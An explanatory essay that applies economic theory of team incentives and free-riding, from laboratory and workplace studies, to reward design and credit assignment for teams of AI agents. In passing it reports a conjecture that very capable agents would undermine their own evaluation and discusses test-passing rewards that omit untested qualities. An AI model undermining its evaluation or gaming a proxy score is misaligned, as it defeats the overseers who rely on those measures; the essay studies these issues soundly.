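Wang and Huang's assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that harm grows without limit. If the qualities matter equally and the evaluation correctly weights the ones it covers, the loss in the square-root example is about 1% of the achievable value with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. The loss shrinks again because an evaluation that covers almost nothing draws little effort, which leaves the agent to follow the part of its behaviour that already reflects the designer's goal. More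 tools could still be dangerous for other reasons. For example, Wang and Huang conjecture that very capable agents would start to undermine the evaluation itself.

They also warn against replacing many measures with a single overall score because, they argue, one number loses the most information. Dai and Toikka recommend paying everybody on the basis of one number, but their number is the true value of what the team produced. Even in Wang and Huang's model, a single score that weighted every quality properly would cause no distortion. A team of coding agents rewarded for passing tests is also judged by a single number, but that number omits whatever the tests do not cover.

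## Do people shirk as the theory predicts?

In the firm of six, selfish workers who share revenue equally would each supply 12.5 units of effort, a sixth of the efficient 75. *Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) recreated this firm in a computer laboratory, and with practice the student participants moved most of the way towards the selfish prediction. Team pay does better in studies of real workplaces, but those studies seldom test the same thing.

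### Six strangers in a laboratory

The experiment involved 408 undergraduates at New York University. In all but the monitoring sessions, a computer divided twelve students at random into two groups of six, and nobody learned who else was in their group. In each round, every student chose a number from 0 to 100. The number stood for effort, although the instructions called it only a "decision number", and a table showed the cost of each choice. The computer summed the six numbers, added a random number between −40 and 40 to represent luck, and multiplied the result by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. Students saw what their group had produced but not what any other member had chosen. After 25 rounds, the same groups played another 25 under a different pay scheme.

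Thirty-three groups began with equal sharing. Their average effort fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the 25th.

In theory, the other schemes gave students stronger reasons to work. Payments in the table are in francs, the experiment's currency. The predictions assume that members are selfish and expect one another to play the intended equilibrium.

| Scheme | Each member's pay | Predicted effort | What the students did |
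|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | A sixth of revenue | 12.5 | Fell from 34.9 to 18.6 |
| Forcing contract | A sixth of revenue if it reaches 675, otherwise 1.125 | 75 | Effort collapsed in groups that kept missing the target |
| Profit sharing | A sixth of revenue if it reaches 112.5, otherwise nothing | 19.1 | Low effort, with little variation between groups |
| Gainsharing | A sixth of revenue if the group matches its own earlier average, otherwise nothing | No prediction | Began about as low as profit sharing, with more variation between groups |
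| Competing teams | A sixth of revenue, plus 60 if the team beats a rival team or minus 60 if it loses | 75 | Highest average output, but well below the prediction |
| Monitoring, 70% chance of a check | 112.5, or 18.75 if caught below 75 | 75 | Median of 75 |
| Monitoring, 30% chance of a check | The same | 0 | Median near 0 for students used to frequent checks, sometimes higher for the rest |

Competing teams did best of the group schemes. But under every group scheme, average output in the last five rounds was below 300 units (50 per member), while the efficient output was 450.

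Only frequent monitoring produced efficient effort, and it wasn't a team scheme, because each student's pay depended on their own number. A student who supplied 75 units netted 56.25 francs for certain. One who idled netted 46.88 francs on average when the chance of being checked was 70%, and 84.38 when it was 30%. A selfish student would therefore work only if the chance was above 60%. The students behaved much as this predicts, but there were only 30 of them, in two sets of 15 that faced the two probabilities in opposite orders.

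Nalbantian and Schotter conclude that monitoring is effective but costly, since the chance of a check must be high. Their experiment included no cost of checking, though, and the chance needed depends on how much a shirker would lose if caught. If the firm checked only 30% of the time, it would have to raise the wage to just over 206 francs to deter shirking, which is more than a worker produces. It could instead keep the wage at 112.5 francs and impose a fine of a little over 75 francs on anyone it caught shirking.

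### How a sound contract collapsed

Efficient effort is an equilibrium under the forcing contract, a version of the group bonus that Holmström proposed, but luck makes that equilibrium unattractive. When all six members supply 75 units, output is as likely to fall below the target as above it, so they collect the large payment only about half the time. Each member nets about 3.5 francs on average, while a member who does nothing gets 1.125 for certain.

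A small lapse by one member is enough to make working unprofitable for the others. If one member supplies 65 units instead of 75, the chance of reaching the target falls to about 38%, and each of the five who stayed at 75 loses more than 11 francs on average. Nalbantian and Schotter call an equilibrium this fragile "vulnerable". Once a group had missed its target a few times, members had good reason to expect another miss, and effort fell sharply.

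In their regressions, members under the forcing contract supplied about 9 units more than members of gainsharing groups with a similar past in the first five rounds after a switch from equal sharing. By the last five rounds, they supplied about 17 units less than members of gainsharing groups that had started the scheme at a similar level. In further sessions, the experimenters lowered the target to 240 in one version and removed luck in another. Competing teams still did better.

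Competition is less fragile because a team has to beat only its rival. If everyone has grown slack, a target of 450 is out of reach and a little extra effort earns almost nothing, but that effort can still beat an equally slack rival. The computer drew each group's luck separately, so this advantage did not come from cancelling shared luck, the only benefit of competition in Holmström's analysis. Holmström assumes that workers settle on the equilibrium the employer intends, whereas the students had to find it themselves.

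The scheme also balances the budget across the two teams, since the losers pay the winners, but Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to it because pay depends on both teams' outputs.

A group's experience under one scheme affected its effort under the next. Groups that had been through equal sharing supplied less effort in practically every round of the next scheme than groups that started with that scheme. Among them, groups whose members had ended equal sharing below 10 units of effort began the next scheme about 19 units lower than groups that had stayed above 30.

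Good experience did not carry over in the same way. When groups switched to equal sharing from another scheme, neither the earlier scheme nor their success under it detectably affected their first five rounds. The theory offers a reason for the difference. A selfish member's best choice under equal sharing does not depend on what the others do. But under a group target, working is worthwhile only for a member who trusts the others to work, and members who have seen their group's output fall have little of that trust left.

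### Team pay at work

The students in the laboratory could not talk, see one another's choices or find out whom to blame, all of which workers can usually do. The laboratory setting therefore lacked most of what might keep colleagues from shirking.

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying workers for their own output to paying groups for theirs. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although the change in pay alone should have lowered it through free-riding. The gain was greatest for the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined. Workers were not randomly assigned to teams, and the more able ones tended to join first. The plant also reorganised the work, which let team members specialise. The 14% therefore reflects the new pay, the new methods and who joined the teams, so it doesn't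 show that free-riding was absent.

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2012), in *Team Incentives*, ran an experiment on a British fruit farm during the 2005 harvest. Pickers worked in teams of five. Each picked a separate row, and the team split its earnings equally. Once a week, workers could form new teams, provided that all five members agreed. The experiment had three stages:

- From June, the farm paid each team for every kilogram it picked.
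- From 4 August, it also posted a daily chart that ranked the teams by productivity.
- From 2 September, it added a weekly cash prize for the most productive team at each site and for each type of fruit.

The rankings cut average productivity by 14%. The prizes then raised it by 24% from that lower level.

Bandiera and colleagues attribute the fall in productivity to changes in who worked with whom. Before the rankings, many pickers teamed up with friends, who are less inclined to free-ride on each other. The rankings made placing high more attractive, so able pickers left their friends for other able pickers. Free-riding worsened in the teams they left, and productivity fell only among the less productive teams. Teams that stayed together showed no decline under the rankings, which supports this account, although teams that chose to stay together may have been unusual. Those that stayed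 together under the prizes picked 25% more. Across the farm, the extra effort under the prizes more than made up for the loss of teams of friends, but the weakest tenth of teams ended up less productive than when the season began.

All the teams went through the stages at the same time because the researchers feared that pickers left out of a scheme would notice and react. This left no untreated group, so they checked three earlier seasons and found no systematic change in productivity around the two dates. The experiment also had no stage with individual pay, so it can't show how much output the farm lost by splitting pay five ways.

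The cleanest evidence comes from a German bakery chain with 193 shops. In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) randomly chose the sales teams in about half of the shops to receive a bonus from April to June 2014. A team earned €100 in any month in which it met its sales target, and €50 more for each percentage point above it, up to €300. The average shop had seven staff and sold about €27,000 of goods a month. Sales and customer visits both rose by about 3%, and each euro of bonus brought in €3.80 of sales and €2.10 of profit. The chain then extended the bonus to all its shops, and the gap between the two groups of shops closed. Some of the chain's managers had opposed the bonus because they expected free-riding to make it useless.

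The sales staff had previously earned a fixed wage, so the trial compared a weak incentive with none. Even a selfish worker may do a little more for a small share of a bonus, so a 3% rise in sales is compatible with a good deal of free-riding. The chain could not test a stronger individual bonus because it did not measure what each person sold.

Differences between the shops are more informative about free-riding. About 30% of the staff held "mini-jobs", which pay up to €450 a month tax-free. The chain left them out of the scheme because a bonus could have made their whole income taxable. Their colleagues still stood to gain if the mini-jobbers worked harder, so they had a reason to urge them on. But the bonus had less effect in shops where mini-jobbers made up more of the staff, and above a certain share it had none. Friebel and colleagues infer that peer pressure did little and that each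 worker's effort was worth more when others also worked hard. Preparing sandwiches for the next shift, for example, is worth more if that shift serves customers quickly.

Some field evidence fits the theory better. In *Incentives and Worker Behavior*, Weiss found that workers responded to several pay schemes as self-interested people would, and that group pay narrowed the spread in their productivity.

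### Why colleagues hold back less than strangers

The explanation closest to standard economics is repeated contact. A worker who will need the same colleagues next week has a reason to work today. The New York students met for 25 rounds and still slackened, but they could not tell who was letting the group down, and they knew when the rounds would end. The fruit pickers could see one another along the rows and could refuse to have a slacker in next week's team, and anyone without a team could not work that week. This kind of discipline requires members, human or not, who recognise one another, remember what happened and care about later rewards.

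Sorting can help if cooperative people end up working together. *Performance Pay, Group Selection and Group Performance* (Königstein and Ruchala, 2007) reports an experiment with 323 students in which an employer offered terms for both individual and group work. In the group task, a unit of effort cost a student 2 points and returned at most 1.875, so a selfish student would make no effort. More generous terms nevertheless drew more students into groups and raised their effort. Most of the improvement came from attracting cooperative people, and a smaller part came from motivating those already there. Sorting requires members who differ and have some choice of where to work, so it would not help a team of identical copies.

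*Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear, 1992) adds peer pressure to the standard model as a loss that a worker suffers for falling short of what colleagues expect. In the firm of six, a worker at 75 units gains 25 cents from the last unit, which costs him $1.50. To keep him there, his colleagues would have to make each missing unit feel as bad as losing $1.25, which is also what the five of them together lose when he skips it.

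Applying peer pressure is often unpleasant, though, and a worker who persuades a colleague to supply one more unit gains only 25 cents from it. Workers may therefore free-ride on one another's nagging as they do on one another's work. The bakery staff may have faced this problem with the mini-jobbers. Pressure can also leave workers worse off even when it raises output, if it is unpleasant enough.

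Kandel and Lazear distinguish shame, which others can inflict only if they see the shirking, from guilt, which a worker feels even when nobody is looking. Visibility mattered in Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti's 2009 study of supermarket cashiers. Slow cashiers sped up when they worked within sight of faster ones, but there was no gain when the cashiers could not monitor one another, according to *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2022). Shame and guilt are human feelings, and although an artificial agent might respond to a teammate's reproach, Kandel and Lazear's model gives no reason to expect it unless the reproach affects something the agent is trying to obtain.

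Freeman and colleagues looked for guilt among 248 students at Zhejiang University, who worked in anonymous pairs. Each student dragged sliders on a screen to their midpoints, and each pair either split its earnings equally, paid each member for their own sliders or gave everything to the member who did more. Equal sharing halves a student's reward for each slider, so selfish students should have done less under it. But the equal-sharing pairs outperformed the winner-takes-all pairs and did about as well as those paid individually. Some pairs earned nothing unless they jointly reached a target, which 72% did under equal sharing, 64% under individual pay and 56% under winner-takes-all.

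The strong result under equal sharing came from the less able student in each pair, who perhaps did not want to let a better partner down. The experiment is limited as evidence about hidden effort because each student could watch the partner's score rise, and because people doing this task tend to respond little to money. If students move sliders about as fast as they can whatever the pay, halving the reward won't slow them much.

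Guilt is one reason why people may act as if a teammate's gain were partly their own. Economists call this concern for others a social preference. Suppose each worker in the firm of six values a dollar that goes to a colleague as much as w dollars of their own. An extra unit of effort still brings the worker 25 cents, but it also brings each of the five colleagues 25 cents, and the worker values each of those gains at 25w cents. The worker therefore supplies 12.5 + 62.5w units.

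| Value placed on a colleague's dollar | Effort of each worker |
|---|---|
| $0 | 12.5 |
| $0.10 | 18.8 |
| $0.36 | 35 |
| $0.67 | 54 |
| $1 | 75 |

By this measure, the New York students at first acted as if a stranger's franc were worth 36% of one of their own, and by the end about 10%. A fixed concern for others can't explain that fall. Some students may have needed time to see that choosing a low number paid better. Others may have been willing to contribute only as long as the rest of the group did, and cut back as its output fell.

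People who know their teammates can care much more about them. *Letting Down the Team*, by Babcock, Bedard and colleagues, reports two field experiments that assigned people to teams whose members could meet repeatedly. In one experiment, people worked as hard as if they valued a teammate's extra dollar at two thirds of their own. In the other, they worked as if they valued it at twice their own. In the firm of six, a value of two thirds would bring effort to about 54 units, and any value above one would make people work more than is efficient. Babcock and colleagues trace the effect to social channels, so the figures may reflect fear of a teammate's disapproval as well as affection.

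The formula applies to any agent that weighs its teammates' rewards against its own costs. The bakery staff and the fruit pickers came to work with whatever concern they had for one another, and their employers did not have to write it into a contract. The designer of an artificial team can choose w directly when writing each agent's reward, and setting w to one gives every member a reason to supply the efficient 75 units.

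## Does Holmström's result apply to learning agents that share a reward?

In the firm of six, a worker who values a colleague's dollar as much as his own has the same incentive as one who receives the firm's entire revenue. No partnership could pay all its members that way, because six workers who bring in $675 would need a total of $4,050. But a designer who trains six agents can give each of them the full team score, so Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to most AI teams. The problem returns if each agent's reward subtracts its own effort but includes only part of the benefit. Under any reward, agents still have to learn which of their actions help, and this gets harder as the team grows.

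### A reward that nobody has to fund

A training reward is only a number, so raising one agent's reward takes nothing from another agent or from the designer. If a team scores 675, each of its six agents can receive 675. Holmström's theorem assumes a balanced budget, in which the rewards add up to the team's score, but here they add up to six times the score.

A human firm could imitate this only if an outsider gave every worker the whole revenue in return for a fixed fee of $562.50. The outsider would then profit when the team failed, and so would have a reason to bribe a worker to slack. In training, nobody profits from failure, so nobody has a reason to bribe an agent. The fee's counterpart in training is a baseline, such as a typical score for the task, which training methods often subtract from an agent's reward. Kuba, Wen and colleagues explain in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent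 Policy Gradients* (2021) that subtracting an amount the agent's own action can't affect leaves its average update unchanged, much as the fee leaves a worker's best effort unchanged.

Designers can also add rewards for particular roles. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes a coder and a tester that both receive a weighted team reward based on how many trusted tests the finished program passes. The coder is also rewarded for the pass rate of its own code, and the tester is also rewarded if a correct reference program passes the tester's tests. These rewards don't have to add up to the value of the program, and in this case they don't.

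If no agent has a cost of its own, a fully shared reward makes the best team behaviour a Nash equilibrium. The best behaviour is the combination of actions with the highest average team score, so no agent can raise that average by changing its action alone. Each agent's reward is the team score, so no agent can gain from such a change. This holds for any number of agents and any way of combining their actions. A second assumption of the theorem also fails here, because Border's version requires every member's cost to rise strictly with effort.

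Luck doesn't weaken the argument either. Rasmusen points out that budget-breaking contracts do not generally produce efficient effort from risk-averse people. But standard training raises an agent's average reward, so it doesn't make the agent risk-averse unless the designer builds that in.

Worse equilibria may exist alongside the best one. Suppose a planner and an executor can each use an old or a new file format. The team scores 100 if both use the new format, 60 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. When both use the old format, an agent that switches alone lowers its own reward from 60 to 0. An agent does better with the new format only if its teammate uses it more than 37.5% of the time, so two learning agents that both start below that level will tend to settle on the old one. Neither is free-riding, since neither saves any effort by keeping the old format.

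### When the problem returns

Yu and Pant argue that teams of AI agents face exactly the economists' problem, because the agents share the system's success but each has its own computing costs. Costs such as electricity affect an agent's behaviour only if training deducts them from that agent's reward, so the argument depends on how the reward is defined.

In an AI version of the example, six agents replace the six workers, and each chooses how much computing to use, up to 100 units. Each unit adds 1.5 to the team score, and e units cost e²/100, as before. The designer wants to maximize the team score minus the agents' total computing costs. The table applies the firm's formulas to five possible rewards. Its figures are calculated from the example and are not results that Yu and Pant report.

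| Reward for each agent | Best effort | Team score | Score minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score minus own cost | 75 | 675 | 337.5 |
| A sixth of the score minus own cost | 12.5 | 112.5 | 103.1 |
| A sixth of the score minus a sixth of everyone's costs | 75 | 675 | 337.5 |
| Full score, no cost | 100 | 900 | 300 |
| A sixth of the score, no cost | 100 | 900 | 300 |

An agent that receives the full score minus its own cost stops at the efficient 75. If it receives only a sixth of the score, it stops at 12.5, as a selfish worker would under equal sharing.

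Dividing the score is harmless as long as the reward divides the costs the same way. If an agent receives a sixth of the score and bears a sixth of everyone's costs, the benefit and cost of its effort shrink equally, so 75 is still best. The rewards also add up to the team's output minus its costs. Holmström's partners can't use this contract because nobody can see their effort, but a computer can log how much processing each agent used. A penalty on the whole team works similarly. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a latency penalty to the team's outcome reward. An agent that receives that whole sum fully accounts for both the delay it causes and the benefit it brings.

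Without a cost term, dividing the score by six does not change which action is best, just as any share above zero was enough for Groves's employees, who cared only about their pay. The agents in the example then use all the computing available instead of shirking, although the last unit costs 2 and adds only 1.5.

Running all the agents on the same weights doesn't by itself prevent free-riding. If training rewards each agent's actions with a sixth of the score minus that agent's own cost, the updates still push computing towards 12.5, because the reward leaves out the benefit to the other five. Rewarding every agent's actions with the sum of all six rewards, as Avalon's training does with the rewards of the whole organisation, would push it towards 75.

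Some researchers put the private cost back. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) models several language models as players in a public goods game, where each contribution has a cost and the shared task reward has a multiplier. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game based on Holmström's model. In this game, an agent can give up an immediate reward and incur a cost to reveal a safety fact that only helps a teammate.

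Training often includes a less visible private cost, a penalty for departing from a model's earlier behaviour, known as a KL penalty. With this penalty, dividing the team score changes an agent's best policy. Suppose an agent used to send a helpful message half the time, and sending it raises the team score by 1. If the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the agent's best policy is to send the message about 88% of the time when it receives the full score, but about 58% of the time when it receives a sixth of the score.

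*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a training method with some of these features. The method divides each subagent's training signal by the number of subagents that receive one, so that runs with many subagents don't dominate the updates, but it does not divide the KL penalty. This makes the penalty stronger relative to what the subagents learn from the score. However, all the agents share one set of weights and one penalty, so the case differs from that of six separate agents each weighing a sixth of the benefit against its own cost.

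### Why teammates make the score harder to learn from

Agents with good incentives still have to learn which actions work. A simple calculation, which is not from the papers discussed below, shows how teammates make this harder.

Suppose each of n agents can do its job in two ways. The better way adds 1 to the team score and the worse way adds nothing, and every agent chooses between them at random with equal probability. An agent that sees only the team score can compare the average score after each of its two choices. The true difference is 1, but its teammates' choices also change the score. Each teammate's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has a variance of 1/4. Since the teammates choose independently, the variances of their contributions add up to (n − 1)/4.

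1. After m runs, the agent has tried each way about m/2 times.
2. The average of m/2 scores has a variance of (n − 1)/4 divided by m/2, which is (n − 1)/2m.
3. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, (n − 1)/m, so its typical error is the square root of (n − 1)/m.
4. For the true difference of 1 to be twice the typical error, the agent needs m = 4(n − 1) runs.

A team of 6 therefore needs 20 runs, a team of 100 needs 396, and a team of 1,000 needs 3,996. These are totals for the team, because all the agents can learn from the same runs. At this level of accuracy, about one agent in 44 would still prefer the worse way. Making it unlikely that any agent does so would multiply the number of runs by a further factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

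Giving each agent 1/n of the score would not change these numbers, because it shrinks the difference and the error by the same factor. But if each agent could see its own contribution, two runs would be enough, one for each way of working.

The proportional growth in variance depends on teammates choosing independently. If they are copies that all make the same choice in a given run, the variance they add grows with the square of their number. The noise also fades as agents settle on a choice. A teammate that picks the better option 95% of the time adds less than a fifth of the variance of one that picks at random. But an agent that has settled this far seldom tries the alternative, so it learns little about it.

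Kuba and colleagues proved a general version of the result. They compared an agent that learns from the joint outcome with one that learns from its own action's average outcome across everything its teammates might do. The extra variance in the first agent's updates is at most proportional to the number of teammates, so it could grow more slowly in a particular team.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the variance in a game where each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources and all the agents share a penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for a team 300 times as large.

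The effect also appears in teams of language models. Ben-Gal and Tong compared the shared reward with an estimate of how much worse the team would have done without a given agent. The estimate was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. With nine agents, copies that learned from the estimate beat copies that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the three-agent teams, they tried a hybrid signal. The shared reward was about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid, but the hybrid didn't improve training. Small teams may therefore have little to gain from less noisy signals.

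### What Bagnell and Ng proved

A more sophisticated method than comparing averages might need fewer runs, but the roughly proportional growth in Bagnell and Ng's worst case applies to every method that learns from the team score alone.

Their problem has no randomness and only one situation. Each agent has one right action, which earns a local reward of 1, and one wrong action, which earns 0. The learner sees only the average of these rewards. It can choose all the agents' actions together, so the difficulty doesn't come from poor coordination.

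The proof compares the number of possible problems with the number of different feedback records a learner could receive. With n agents, there are 2ⁿ possible lists of right actions. Each run produces one of n + 1 scores, so m runs can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records. A learner that follows a fixed procedure gives one answer for each record, so if m is too small, it has too few possible answers to come close to most of the lists. To get within 5% of the best score, the learner needs at least (0.32n − 1.4)/ln(n + 1) runs, where ln is the natural logarithm.

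For 1,000 agents, this gives 47 runs, far fewer than in the calculation with averages, partly because a coordinated learner can design its experiments. For 100,000 traffic lights with one run a day, the formula implies that learning takes at least about 2,800 days. Bagnell and Ng suggest that it might take on the order of 100,000 days, but their theorem does not prove this.

If every agent could see its own local reward, a single run would solve this problem. Each agent would keep its action if it earned 1 and switch if it earned 0. In more complicated problems with luck and changing situations, Bagnell and Ng proved that the number of runs can grow only with the logarithm of n, under several conditions:

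- The team score is the average of local rewards that the learner can see.
- Each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, and the learner knows who they are.
- While exploring, the team meets every local situation often enough to measure its effects.

The learner uses the local data to estimate how the whole system works, then computes a good policy from the estimate. All the agents collect data in parallel, so a larger team needs more runs only to make sure that none of its many estimates is badly wrong. Finding the policy may still take an enormous amount of computation.

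In one of Bagnell and Ng's simulations, computers in a ring were more likely to fail if their neighbours had failed, and agents had to decide which machines to reboot. The number of examples needed to learn from the global reward grew roughly in proportion to the number of machines. The number needed to learn from neighbourhood rewards stayed about the same, even with more than 100 machines. But agents that learn only from neighbourhood rewards may ignore effects further away, so they are not guaranteed to reach the best result for the whole network.

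Most teams of language models don't meet these conditions. A planner's decision may affect every other agent, and there is no obvious way to score an intermediate report on its own so that all the local scores add up to the quality of the final answer.

### What later work has added

Several later methods use knowledge of which agents affect each other to remove noise. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) drops the rewards of teammates that an agent doesn't influence, because those rewards add noise to the agent's updates without changing them on average. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how much such omissions reduce variance. Under its assumptions, the reduction can grow in proportion to the number of agents left out.

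Another approach is to compare each run's score with a counterfactual baseline, which is the team's average score if the teammates act as they did in that run and the agent's action is drawn at random from its policy. Suppose the teammates have added 53 points and the agent is equally likely to add 0 or 1. The baseline is then 53.5, so adding 1 produces a signal of +0.5, which would be the same for any teammates' total. Kuba and colleagues proved that with this baseline, their limit on the extra variance no longer depends on the number of agents.

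Yang and Liu say that the noise still grows with the size of the team under such methods. The disagreement may come from how well the learner knows the baseline. Kuba and colleagues assume that the learner knows the exact value of every combination of actions, but in practice it has to estimate those values from the same noisy scores.

Yang and Liu's method avoids the problem by using outside knowledge, in the form of an engineering model that describes an efficient state of the system, such as a good balance of load among servers. Each agent learns to move the system towards that state. They proved that the variance and the number of training iterations then need not grow with the number of agents. The main condition is that moving towards the model's target improves the team's result. In simulated cloud scheduling, their method and two standard methods performed similarly with two agents.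 With ten agents, theirs reached a reward of −9.7, while the standard methods remained near −29, even after more training. A team of language models that writes a report has no comparable model of a good intermediate state.

Some problems get harder much faster than the team grows. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives an example in which the probability that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. This can happen when a team scores only if every agent makes the right one of two choices. Six agents choosing at random succeed about once in 64 runs, and twenty succeed about once in a million, so most runs provide no information about what to change. The variance of an update can fall as the team grows, as it does in the 2017 example, so low variance doesn't always mean that learning is easy.

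Despite these results, plain shared rewards often work. Zarov and colleagues point to earlier studies in which a standard learning algorithm with only a team reward matched specialised credit-assignment methods on cooperative tasks in the video game StarCraft. In a hide-and-seek game, agents with shared weights and a team reward learned to divide the work. The proofs concern worst cases and how the problem grows with team size, so they don't rule out success with a few agents and a lot of simulated experience.

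Wu and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage of sharing a signal in teams of language models that search the web. They continued training one already trained model in different ways. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, was initially 72.5%. Accuracy fell to 71.0% after further training with a fully shared signal, but rose to 73.5% when a judge model first labelled each subagent's report. With these labels, the team's failure could no longer lower a subagent's signal for a helpful report, nor could its success raise the signal for a harmful one. The judge rated 32% of reports helpful after this training, compared with 21% after training with the shared signal.

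The differences in accuracy are small. The judge also saw the correct answer to each question, so it added information that the team score did not contain. That supports the view that the agents lacked information about their contributions, since the final answer's correctness was the only team reward in both versions and effort did not reduce any agent's reward.

### Which economic results concern motives and which concern evidence?

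Holmström's impossibility result, the group bonus, the budget breaker and Rasmusen's lotteries all concern how to motivate people who would rather not work and whose pay must be funded. A designer who gives each agent the full team score and doesn't penalize effort needs none of these contracts. They matter again when agents have separate owners who must be paid in money, or when an agent's reward includes a penalty it bears alone but only a fraction of the benefit.

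The results about measurement carry over better, although noise matters for a different reason. An employer subtracts Carla's sales from Ben's because Ben dislikes risky pay. An ordinary learning agent doesn't dislike risk, so r is zero in the formula for the best bonus, 1/(1 + rσ²c″), and the agent should get a full bonus of one however noisy the measure is. But the number of examples needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance. Cutting the variance of Ben's measure from 10 to 1.9 would mean a learning agent in his place needed only about a fifth as many examples. Holmström's conclusion that competition is useful only for extracting information therefore fits learning agents at least as well as salespeople.

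Under a fully shared reward, Alchian and Demsetz's monitor would still need to measure each member's contribution, but would not need to match pay to contribution, because the agents already have a reason to raise the score. The judge in Wu and colleagues' system does this kind of measurement when it separates useful reports from misleading ones.

Holmström and Milgrom's problem of unmeasured tasks remains even if every agent receives the full score and knows exactly how to raise it.

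A designer can therefore give agents the right incentive to raise a given score by copying that score to every agent, but each agent can learn little from the shared score about its own contribution. Difference rewards and Shapley values are meant to give each agent better information, but like the neighbourhood rewards in the ring of computers, they can also change its incentives.

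## What kind of contract is each method of assigning individual credit?

If the foreman could see who was working hard, he could pay each loader for what he added. Output is worth $100 when both work hard and $60 when only one does, so each adds $40. A loader who eases off adds nothing and earns nothing. A loader needs $25 to make up for the fatigue of hard work. He earns $40 for it, or $30 if the other man eases off, so both work hard whatever they expect of each other. The foreman pays out $80 and keeps $20.

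Methods of assigning credit to AI agents follow rules like this one, but give each agent a number instead of a wage. As contracts, they differ in what share of its marginal contribution an agent receives as credit, whether the credits add up to the team score, what the designer must know, and how noisy the signal is.

### Paying for what an agent adds

The foreman's rule is a difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had if this agent had taken some default action and everyone else had acted as they did. Here the default action is easing off. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA called one version the "Wonderful Life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares the reward to the change in the overall score if the agent "had never existed".

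Economists had arrived at a similar payment in a different way. Groves studied a conglomerate whose branches affect one another only through the head office's decisions. Suppose the head office has one spare machine, which would earn $30 in the northern branch and $20 in the southern one. Only the branch managers know these figures. If each manager keeps his own branch's profit, the southern manager will claim that the machine would earn $40 in his.

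Groves solved this by paying each manager his own branch's profit, plus the profit the head expects the other branches to make, minus a fixed charge. If the southern manager tells the truth, the machine goes north, and he receives the $30 it should earn there. If he lies, he gets the machine and receives the $20 it earns him. He therefore tells the truth, and the charge doesn't affect his choice because he pays it either way.

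The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, charges each manager the profit the other branches could have made without that manager. Each manager therefore receives the total profit with the branch minus the total without it, which is a difference reward with absence as the default. The northern manager receives $10, because the conglomerate earns $30 with his branch and would have earned $20 without it. The southern branch adds nothing, so its manager receives nothing. The head office keeps the remaining $20.

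*Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, states a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. If people could have any preferences, an efficient mechanism makes honesty everyone's best choice, whatever the others report, only if its payments have Groves's form. The short proof of Holmström's result had a similar step, in which each member had to receive all of any extra output.

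Groves designed his scheme to get honest reports, while a difference reward is meant to produce useful actions. His scheme also protects managers from one another's mistakes, because each receives the profit that the head expects from the other branches rather than their actual profit. This works because a branch's profit depends only on its own manager and the head. Team production has no separate profits to add up, so the designer has to work out what the joint output would have been without each agent's contribution.

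Groves didn't require the payments to add up to the organisation's payoff. He noted that they could be "success indicators" instead of money, and a training reward is one such indicator.

### Dividing the whole score

The Shapley value divides the entire team score among the agents according to their contributions. If the agents join the team one at a time, each can be credited with the increase in the score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that increase over all possible joining orders. In any order the increases add up to the team score, so the averages do too.

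For the loaders, joining means starting to work hard. The first to join raises output from $30 to $60, and the second raises it from $60 to $100. Each is first in half of the orders, so each receives an average of $35, plus half of the $30 they would have produced anyway, for a total of $50. If one eases off, he receives only $15, so he loses $35 of pay to save $25 of fatigue. Both therefore work hard, and the budget balances. Holmström's theorem doesn't rule this out, because pay now depends on who did what as well as on the total.

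The Shapley value balances the budget and marginal-contribution payments do not (Gopalakrishnan 2013, *Characterizing Distribution Rules for Cost Sharing Games*). But the Shapley value needs far more information. According to *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026), which compares ways of dividing a joint cost among consumers, the Shapley value requires evaluating all 2ᴺ groups that N members can form, while VCG requires N + 1 evaluations. For Avalon's nine agents, that is 512 evaluations against 10, and for twenty agents, more than a million against 21. Even the VCG calculation can be a burden, because each payment requires solving the whole planning problem again with one agent removed (*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, 2026).

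### Two tasks on which the schemes disagree

Both rules make the loaders work hard, but in other cases the two rules can lead agents to behave differently. In the next two examples, each agent's reward is its credit minus its own cost, which might be the computing it uses.

Suppose a task worth 12 requires two agents, A and B. Working costs A 8 and B 2, which leaves a surplus of 2. Whichever agent joins last adds the full 12, so the Shapley value gives each agent 6. A would lose 2 by working, so it won't work, and B then has no reason to work either.

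A difference reward pays each agent 12, because the score would be zero if either one were missing. The first agent comes out 4 ahead and the second 10 ahead, so neither gains by stopping. The payments total 24 for a task worth 12. Rewards in training need no funding, but an employer would have to get the other 12 from another source. Both agents staying idle is also an equilibrium, since an agent that works alone adds nothing.

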